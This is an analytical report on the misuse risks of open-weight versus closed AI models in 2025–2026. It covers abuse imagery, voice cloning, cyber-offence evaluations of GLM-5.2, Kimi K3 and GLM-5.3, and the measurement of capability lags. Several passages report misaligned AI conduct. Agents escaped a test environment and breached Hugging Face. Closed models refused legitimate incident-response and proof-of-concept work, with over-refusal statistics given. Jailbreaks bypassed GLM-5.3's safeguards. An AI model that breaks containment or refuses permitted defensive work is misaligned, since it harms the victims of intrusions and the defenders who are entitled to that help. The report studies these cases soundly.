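From reading offenders' forums, IWF analysts concluded that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice for offenders" because people can run them offline, without filters or monitoring. Some forums ban members who try to use hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the company will keep records that lead back to members. One dark-web forum that analysts examined in December 2025 offered 202 tuned models, including some that reproduced the likeness of identified victims.

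This is a judgment by experienced analysts, who did not publish the share of images that came from each kind of tool. It is still stronger evidence about openness than anything in the record of text-model misuse, because the offenders said they choose open models to avoid being monitored. Monitoring is the main safeguard a closed developer can add.

The harm also lasts, because police can't recall the copies of a model after arresting the person who made it. The IWF documented freely downloadable models trained on abuse images of a woman it calls Olivia, who was a young child at the time and is now in her twenties.

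IWF analysts warn in *Harm without limits* that single applications now make abusive images with minimal effort. But the charity's web page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* attributes many of the images to powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master. Both can be true, because committed offenders build elaborate set-ups at home while others pay for a website that makes the images.

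IWF found such websites in 2025. Some were AI companion sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and would generate criminal images alongside the chat. Members of the public had reached them through advertisements on mainstream social media. These services are hosted and have accounts and an operator, but a hosted service can run an open-weight model. In 2023, Lakatos had traced the growth of "undressing" sites to open-weight image models. An operator who downloads an open model and sells access to it gives customers a convenient hosted tool without the safeguards of a responsible developer.

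### Grok and the failure of a closed tool

The largest documented burst of sexualised AI images came from Grok, a model that its developer, xAI, fully controlled. In late December 2025 xAI made it easy for people on X, its social network, to have Grok edit photographs others had posted. Users asked it to put women, and in some cases children, into bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly.

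Extrapolating from a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear and underwear, which is broader than the 2024 paper's definition of intimate imagery, and did not establish which pictures were made without consent. Even if only a tenth were, Grok would have taken a few days to pass the 100,000 images that made a Telegram bot notorious in 2020.

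X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, and in mid-January said it had blocked edits that put real people into revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. IWF had also said that its analysts had found criminal images of girls on a dark-web forum whose users claimed to have made them with Grok. The forum bans described above were therefore not universal.

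In 2023 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that safeguards on closed models were "relatively more effective" against sexual imagery. Grok's case shows that this depends on whether the developer wants them to be effective. In the formula used for R1, p_closed was close to 1 for the edits Grok was willing to make in early January, so an open model offered almost no advantage to anyone who didn't mind working in public. After X changed the rules, p_closed fell and the advantage of using an open model grew again.

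Missing safeguards allowed Grok to produce the images, and one company decision ended most of the problem within weeks, although the pictures already made could still circulate. No equivalent correction exists for the models on Civitai because their weights are open. For the same reason, Stability AI could not have made such a correction to Stable Diffusion in 2023, whatever pressure governments applied.

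Openness seems to matter most for child abuse material made by organised offenders, because they avoid monitored services. Convenience matters more for a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate. IWF cites a 2023 case in Spain, in which 20 girls came forward and police identified 11 boys as having made or spread the images, and a 2024 wave of cases in South Korea that affected more than 200 schools, universities and military units. More than 80% of the people arrested in South Korea were teenagers. Few of them are likely to have set up a model at home, and they used apps and Telegram channels that could have been shut down.

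Surveys of victims can't establish which tools were used, because children rarely know how a picture was made. A study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT, which IWF cites, found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In Britain, children sent 420 reports of suspected fakes to Report Remove, a takedown service, in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that the suspected fakes include images altered with ordinary editing software.

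### Hosting sites, payment firms and platforms

Kapoor and colleagues favoured cracking down on models built for abuse, and on the images themselves, over trying to contain general image models. Bommasani and colleagues added that licensing schemes aimed at the most expensive models would miss this harm, because image generators take far less computing power to train. They left open whether action by sites such as Civitai and by social media platforms would work better. Several such efforts have followed.

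In May 2025, shortly after Hawkins published his count, Civitai announced that it would remove models that depict real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. The 2024 paper had recommended this step, and Civitai hosted most of the models. Two months later, 404 Media found more than 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face, many of which users had saved and moved there from Civitai. That is about a seventh of Hawkins's total, so the ban probably made the models harder to find but did not eliminate them.

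A clearer success came that month when Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfake videos, closed permanently after a provider it depended on stopped serving it. Much of its content was made with older face-swapping software, so the closure shows that pressure on distribution can work whatever tool made the content.

Undressing sites have survived better. Lakatos counted 24 million visitors to 34 of them in September 2023. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 85 sites with an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. The studies used different lists and measures, but they suggest that demand did not collapse, even though San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in 2024 and forced several offline. Indicator also found that many of the sites relied on Amazon, Google or Cloudflare for hosting or sign-in. Those firms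 could refuse to serve the sites, a control that had been only partly tried.

Platforms have mostly dealt with images after publication. The American Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, though only since May 2026. Removal can limit how far an image spreads on a large site but not in encrypted groups, a weakness that Kapoor and colleagues had foreseen.

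### Criminal law

Legislators have moved from banning images towards banning the models that make them. The table uses *Harm without limits* for the position in March 2026 and the Free Press Journal for the newer British offence.

| Jurisdiction | AI-generated abuse images | Models built to produce them |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Illegal to make, possess or distribute | Illegal to develop, with up to five years in prison |
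| United States | Illegal to make, under child abuse law if a real child is depicted and obscenity law if not; 45 states have their own statutes | No specific federal offence |
| European Union | No uniform ban; national laws differ | Proposed offence under negotiation |

The British offence applies to people who adapt general-purpose image models for abuse, not to the models themselves, as Kapoor and colleagues wanted. Britain also moved to let approved bodies such as the IWF test whether AI models can produce this material. Testers could not safely do this before because creating the images is a crime.

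In February 2025 Europol coordinated an operation across 19 countries against a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse material. Police identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests, and Europol said the lack of national laws on such material made the investigation exceptionally difficult. A US district court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of such material. In the EU, member governments have proposed exempting personal use from the new directive. If the exemption survives, it would weaken the law where detection is hardest, when people run open models on their own machines. IWF (2026) used its half-year figures to press the EU for action.

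It is too early to say whether these laws reduce abuse. IWF's counts were still rising in the first half of 2026, but the British offence was new and no single country can reach most of the production. Prosecutors also have to find people who deliberately work offline. The evidence so far suggests that controls on hosting and payment remove the most visible supply and raise the effort needed, but determined users keep their copies.

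### Voice cloning

The 2024 papers had little evidence either way on the marginal risk of open voice-cloning models. The scam at issue was a phone call in which a criminal imitates a relative in trouble and asks for money. Bommasani and colleagues hoped that sign-up checks and tracing would deter some criminals from using closed services.

Tracing worked in one famous case. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the primary. The audio security firm Pindrop concluded that the voice came from ElevenLabs, a hosted service, which reportedly suspended the account responsible. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. But these calls impersonated the president and reached thousands of people, some of whom kept recordings. A grandparent who gets one frightening call usually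 has no recording to analyse.

Companies have also been free to omit the deterrent. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports examined six commercial voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical check that the speaker had consented. Four required only a name or email address to open an account. If hosted tools will clone a stranger's voice for an anonymous customer, a criminal gains little by downloading an open model instead.

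Open voice models exist too and, like other open models, are hard to withdraw once released. Microsoft released an open speech model, VibeVoice, in August 2025 and disabled its code repository within weeks, saying that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its purpose. By then, others had already copied it. In 2024, OpenAI announced a voice-cloning model but withheld it from general release because of the risk of misuse. This kept the model from criminals, but they could still use alternatives.

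Reported losses to impostor scams are large, but they are weak evidence about voice cloning. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to these scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). That total includes fake officials, companies and technical support, by text, email and phone, and does not separate calls with a cloned voice from the rest. For 2022, the Washington Post reported from FTC data that people had lost about $11 million in phone calls from someone posing as a relative or friend. The FTC's total for impostor scams that year was about $2.6 billion, so even if every one of those calls had used a cloned voice, cloning would have accounted for about 0.4% of the losses.

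That bound is old, leaves out fraud against companies, and misses the many victims who never report. In early 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call in which all the apparent senior colleagues were fake. Investigators have not publicly identified the software. One such loss exceeds a year of reported losses from family-emergency calls, so a total for cloning losses would depend heavily on a few corporate frauds.

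To attribute a scam to an open model, an investigator would have to obtain the audio, establish that it was synthetic, and match it to a particular generator. Hosted companies can search their own records for a match, but nobody holds such records for a model on a private computer, and a criminal can remove a watermark. Solved cases will therefore overstate the share of scams made with hosted tools, as with text models. IWF's evidence has a similar gap. Its analysts have seen abuse videos that appeared to have cloned voices, but they do not normally assess reports that contain only audio.

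The marginal risk from open voice models is still unknown, but current evidence suggests it is unlikely to be large while commercial services remain so lax. If those services start to verify consent and identity, as the better ones have begun to do, criminals will have more reason to switch to open models and the marginal risk will rise. Banks and families can defend against scams that use either kind of model, for example by calling back on a known number before sending money.

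## GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and the cyberattack claim in 2026

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws as low. They assumed that defenders would keep the better tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly tested either assumption because both were poor at hacking. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models released in 2026, were much better at it.

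DeepSeek published V4-Pro in April. Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported the following week that GLM-5.2 rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at long, multi-step tasks, for roughly half the running cost. Security researchers worried that automated hacking was becoming cheap. Government testers later judged GLM-5.2 to be some months behind the Anthropic and OpenAI models.

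### UK AISI's estimate of the lag

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The estimate covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, each a candidate for the strongest open-weight hacking model when it was released.

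The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each checking a single skill such as finding a flaw, working out what a compiled program does or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten, and 8 experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

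It also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack in simulated networks. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which the institute estimated would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

The institute measured the lag by looking for a closed model that had performed about as well and counting the months between the two release dates.

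| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The institute summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates the lag for V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even in its own time.

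The evidence that the lag is shrinking is also weaker than the two ranges suggest. The ranges overlap, the newer one comes from only two models, and the older one comes from internal tests that the institute has not published. The institute called the network results weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks. It also said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

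In his newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) suggested that the gap was larger on the networks because open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests while lacking some of the general ability of closed ones. The institute's data fit that explanation but don't establish it. A model that stalls halfway through an attack may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have failed to follow a long plan, and the results don't show which.

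This evidence covers how long open-weight developers took to match the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever recorded. The institute warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 on narrow tasks that both models always solved. These figures are based on advertised prices. The institute's own costs may have differed because it did not buy access from the developers of the open-weight models.

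An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. Repeated runs help if the model fails by chance, as it might when searching a large body of code, but they help much less if it lacks a skill that the attack needs, because then every run stops in the same place.

### What GLM-5.2 would and wouldn't do

CAISI's own tests gave a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimated that the model matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking ability and GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability. But by June closed developers had more capable models, as an excerpt from CAISI's results (in percentages) shows.

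| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

The security company Irregular also compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and found it less reliable. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, in a set of long attack scenarios, the model often completed the early stages but never finished a whole scenario.

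According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risks, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's requests, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

CAISI's tests show that GLM-5.2 had some safeguards. CAISI sent the model 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of 10 tasks from ExploitBench, which ask for a working attack on a flaw without saying that anyone means harm. Its training seems to have taught it to react to stated intentions, which an attacker can leave out.

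The ability scores for closed models need a similar correction. CAISI measured Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with their outer safeguards switched off, to see what the models could do at their best. Ordinary customers got the version with safeguards on, which SaferAI struggled with. For them, GLM-5.2 was often more useful for hacking than Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 was more capable.

In the formula used for R1, the chance of getting help with building attacks was close to 1 for GLM-5.2 (p_open), and some closed developers had sharply reduced it for their own models (p_closed). GLM-5.2's release therefore added most of H, the value of a model's full help, even though closed models had reached the same ability four months earlier.

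Kapoor and colleagues had predicted that developers of closed models would struggle to tell attackers from security engineers, but they did not predict that several would respond by refusing to help either group. These refusals raised the marginal risk of open release and made open-weight models more valuable to defenders.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The 2024 verdict was about finding flaws, which comes before exploiting them and is less harmful. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reported two relevant outside tests.

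Semgrep, a company that sells tools for scanning code, tested how well models detect a common flaw that lets one user of a website reach another user's records. It scored them by F1, which combines precision, P, the share of reported flaws that are real, with recall, R, the share of real flaws that the tool reports:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code scored 37% in one configuration and 28% in another, and Semgrep's own system scored 53% to 61%. In the second test, run by the security company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, more than any other open-weight model and as many as some closed setups. Graphistry's own software with a Claude Opus model solved 35.

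Each company sells the product that came first in its own test, so each had reason to design a test that suited it. Still, the results are plausible and partly support the 2024 view. GLM-5.2 was about as good as an ordinary Claude Code user at finding this type of flaw, so it gave attackers little they could not get from a closed model, which would normally agree to check code for mistakes. Good surrounding software improved results more than the choice of model did, and the firms that build such software mostly sell it to defenders.

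The release made a bigger difference to exploitation, the step of turning a flaw into a working attack. The open-weight model helped with this step, while many closed models didn't.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI had promised to test the model, and did so with CAISI while K3 was still available only through a hosted service. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July and was updated on 12 August.

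K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. The most serious outcome is running the attacker's own code on the target, which K3 did not achieve on any of the 41 flaws and the best closed models achieved on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5.

K3 also finished the whole network attack once in ten runs, within the token limit. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. The strongest closed models finished 6 and 7 runs out of ten. The simulated network also has no staff or security software defending it, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a path designed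 for an attacker to follow.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Within six weeks of GLM-5.2's release, the strongest open-weight model for hacking went from one that stalled a third of the way through the network to one that occasionally finished it.

On 14 August Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, the company said, that Z.ai wanted time to test the model and strengthen its controls. It gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was a mild version of the staged release that OpenAI tried with GPT-2 in 2019.

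Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its weights were released. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they reported that the model could build complete attacks by itself. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this, five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They judged that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, and acknowledged that defenders would benefit too.

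Anthropic sells a competing product and has argued for controlling access to such models, so its judgment of a free rival needs outside support. CAISI provides some. Its own assessment, published on 17 September, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model for cyber work, in a passage Fasano and colleagues quote. Both models can build complete attacks, but they may not be equally good at it.

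If Anthropic is broadly right, an open-weight developer repeated at least part of the April jump in about five months, which is within the lag UK AISI had measured on older models.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned on 17 August about the hacking skills of open-weight models. The article suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat.

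GLM-5.3 has since become part of the baseline for new releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates Beam's effect on cyber offence as "Limited". It compares Beam with 12 open models, including GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The rating may well be fair, but the baseline had moved, as it had with gpt-oss, so a model rated "Limited" in late 2026 can be much better at hacking than one could have been in 2025.

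### The Hugging Face breach from the defenders' side

In mid-July, while testers were still measuring GLM-5.2, Hugging Face had to use it in an emergency. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how a set of AI agents broke in through the system that processes datasets uploaded by users, collected login credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, taking many thousands of actions.

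Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and the combination of several signals revealed the breach. To work out what the agents had done, the company then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, separate real damage from decoys, and list every credential the intruder had touched.

Hugging Face's staff first tried leading closed models through their developers' commercial services. The work involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from an attacker. In a later report, Hugging Face named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and Fortune (2026) quoted it as saying they had "refused a large part of that work".

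The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours. It said the work would usually take days. Running the model privately also let the team avoid sending the attack data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

Hugging Face did not yet know which model the intruder was using, and thought it might be a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight one run without restrictions. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explained that OpenAI had switched off the guardrails for a cybersecurity test, and that the model had broken out of its test environment and into Hugging Face.

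A closed developer's agents carried out the breach, so it is not a case of open-weight models helping attackers. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so it also falls outside the deliberate misuse that Kapoor and colleagues analysed. It is more relevant to their assumption that defenders would have the better tools. The agents ran on some of the strongest closed models in the world with no restrictions, while Hugging Face could not get a weaker closed model to read the evidence.

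Hugging Face advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, and said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. The company's business depends on open-weight models, so it has a reason to tell the story this way. But its account of the refusals is easy to believe, because SaferAI also ran into refusals from Opus 4.7.

Marginal reasoning applies to benefits as well as risks. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have tried DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks but complied after a few attempts. V4-Pro might have done the job more slowly or less well. Hugging Face therefore benefited largely from having any good open-weight model, and less from GLM-5.2 in particular.

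Not every victim could respond this way. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a small company without expensive servers could do useful analysis with a small Qwen model. Another replied that four of Nvidia's compact Spark computers were enough to run GLM-5.2. A medium-sized firm could afford these, but it would need to buy them and learn to use them before an attack.

### Who gets the strongest models first

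Because of the dangers of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly. Fasano and colleagues reported that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had anything comparable.

This is close to what Kapoor and colleagues assumed would happen, and it can protect many more people than are in the programme. If the maintainers of widely used software fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organisations that never had access to Mythos Preview. A few well-chosen partners may be enough for finding and fixing flaws.

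An organisation under attack has to read its own logs, on its own systems, within hours, and can't wait for a partner elsewhere to do it. Access limited to a few selected users doesn't solve this problem unless the organisation is one of them or can get approval very quickly.

A November 2026 benchmark suggests that ordinary access to closed models was still poor for this type of work. *CyberDualEval* (2026) reports results from 1,290 requests to each of ten models. Some asked for a proof of concept, a small demonstration that a flaw is real, which security teams routinely use to decide what to fix and to check that fixes work. Others asked for a full exploit.

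Five of the seven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every request of both types. That included all 157 proof-of-concept requests that the benchmark classed as lower-risk. Among the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five requests, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten and GLM-5.3 refused none.

The refusals bore little relation to risk. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk demonstrations and 75.8% of the higher-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to a sensible pattern, refusing 6 of the 157 lower-risk requests (4%) and 35 of the 273 higher-risk ones (13%). Both an attacker and a security engineer whom Opus 5.5 had refused could have used Terra.

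The benchmark recorded one answer to each request and ran closed and open-weight models through different software, so small differences in refusal rates mean little. Neither limitation can explain the difference between refusing every request and refusing none.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, used Hugging Face's experience to argue for loosening the restrictions. On 19 July he wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on.

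His argument is sound for tasks that open-weight models already do well. When a closed developer refuses to demonstrate a flaw that GLM-5.2 will demonstrate for free, the refusal inconveniences defenders who use the developer's service and barely slows an attacker. The argument fails for harder tasks. In July the best closed models could take over the target in about half of the ExploitBench tasks and K3 in none, so the closed models' refusals denied attackers a capability they couldn't download. GLM-5.3 has probably narrowed that gap since.

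A closed developer could in principle answer any request that the best open-weight model answers and restrict the rest to verified customers. It would have to retest after every major open release. The results in *CyberDualEval* suggest that most closed developers had not done so by November.

### Whether a few months is long enough to patch

UK AISI described the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before everyone has the same ability without safeguards. How much this time helps depends on how fast defenders find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them.

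Suppose that open-weight models catch up after L months, that defenders need d months to find a flaw and write a fix, and that half of the remaining unpatched systems install the fix every h months. The share still exposed when an equal open-weight model arrives is

2^(−(L − d)/h)

The table uses invented values, with d set at two months.

| Lag | Half of remaining systems update every month | Half update every three months |
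|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.4% | 16% |
| 7 months | 3% | 31% |
| 5 months | 13% | 50% |
| 4 months | 25% | 63% |

Cutting the lag from seven months to four multiplies the number of exposed systems by about eight if people update quickly, and doubles it if they update slowly. Web browsers that update themselves do so faster than the rate in either column. Hospital equipment and factory controllers are often updated much more slowly, and many of them would still not be updated after a ten-month lag.

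Finding more flaws doesn't speed up the work of checking and fixing them, and may slow it down. Glasswing's partners found over 10,000 vulnerabilities, but the software's maintainers have to check each one and write a fix, so the number found doesn't measure how much safer anyone became.

A published fix for open-source software also shows an attacker where the flaw was, and systems that haven't installed it remain vulnerable. ExploitBench tests this situation by giving the model a flawed version of the software together with the fix. Open-weight models could not turn such fixes into complete attacks in July, when K3 scored 0 out of 41 on the most serious outcome. Once they can, defenders will have to worry about the time between each fix's publication and its installation, as well as the lag between models. A defender with access to Mythos Preview has no head start on attackers who work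 from published fixes unless its customers install those fixes.

By this measure, Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 achieved little directly. Even at the faster rate in the table, and with fixes ready on the first day, about 70% of systems would still have been exposed after two weeks. The delay did give partners time to deal with the most urgent flaws, and it set a precedent for open-weight developers to warn defenders before releasing a model.

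### The balance between attack and defence

The second assumption of 2024, that the balance would not shift dramatically, is harder to test because nobody measures the balance directly. Officials clearly feared a shift. On 22 June 2026, six days after GLM-5.2 came out, leaders from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Clark wrote in July that the balance was about to change.

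These are forecasts based on tests of attack alone, which measure how far a model can get in a simulated network without defenders. The only detailed account of both sides using AI comes from the Hugging Face breach. The intruder moved through several systems before anyone stopped it, and the defenders reconstructed its actions in hours. That speed supports the 2024 prediction that fast automated analysis would favour defenders, but they gained this advantage only once Hugging Face had a model that would process the logs.

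The evidence of a shift is even weaker for open-weight models. Most recorded cases of criminal use up to mid-2026 involved closed models, although private use of open-weight models is easy to miss. GLM-5.3 had been downloadable for only about a month when Anthropic published its warning, and attacks that use it may take much longer to investigate and attribute.

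## Kimi K3 and the gap between open and closed models

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared on 17 July, the day after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. Until then, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Estimates of K3's lag range from one month to more than six, depending on who measured it and how. The method matters because NTIA had based its 2024 plan for open-weight models partly on this number.

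### How to turn scores into months

Analysts can express the gap as a lag, the number of months between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored as well on the same test. Many published figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many benchmarks.

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.6, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. In the scores Epoch AI published that May, the first closed model to do at least as well appears to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. By this simple measure, K2.6 was five months behind.

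Small differences in score can greatly change how far behind an open-weight model appears to be. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released 13 days before K2.6, scored 149.9, just under the 150.0 of GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. The two open-weight models differed by less than two points, but their lags differed by three months because closed models had made little progress between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

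Epoch AI reduces this problem by allowing for uncertainty in the scores. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. Averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the lag was four months by this test, and six months when the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher.

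Analysts can also convert a gap in points into time. The best score on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year, or about 5 points every four months. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at that rate. It compared this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six or seven months is therefore probably a better estimate of the gap in early 2026 than the four months in Epoch AI's headline, which depends on a generous definition of catching up.

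### What people expected in 2024

In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. TIME reported that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. But according to Fortune (2024), the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI* report had found a month earlier that OpenAI's lead had largely eroded, and it listed Llama 3.1 405B among the models that had caught up, along with closed models from Anthropic, Google and xAI.

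The two reports measured different things about the same model. The sixteen months are the time Meta took to reach a level that OpenAI had reached in March 2023. They don't show how Llama 3.1 405B compared with the closed models on sale when it came out in July 2024. Epoch AI later rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then a month old and the best closed model. Llama stayed level with the best until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

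In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3). That period includes nearly all of the one for which Epoch AI had earlier estimated a one-year lag, so the drop from twelve months to three isn't evidence that open developers had sped up. Epoch AI was now using its index, and it counted a model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, counted as a match for GPT-4 although it scored a point lower.

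The rise to four months in 2026 is no better supported, because four months is well within the earlier interval and Epoch AI had since changed its averaging method. Its figures are consistent with a general lag that hardly changed between 2025 and mid-2026.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap between open and closed models depends most on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the team behind the coding benchmark WeirdML, compared the two on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew.

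The team suspected that developers of open-weight models train more heavily towards public tests, or don't fully remove test questions from their training data. Epoch AI said its own four-month estimate might be too low, partly because open models did poorly on private benchmarks. But the figure from private benchmarks may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI also had access to some questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised closed models' scores.

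An index can only include publicly tested models. Epoch AI noted that closed developers don't always release their most capable models. An index can therefore miss models like Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons instead of test scores. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon of closed models doubles every D months, and is r times as long as that of the best open-weight model, the lag is

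D × log₂ r

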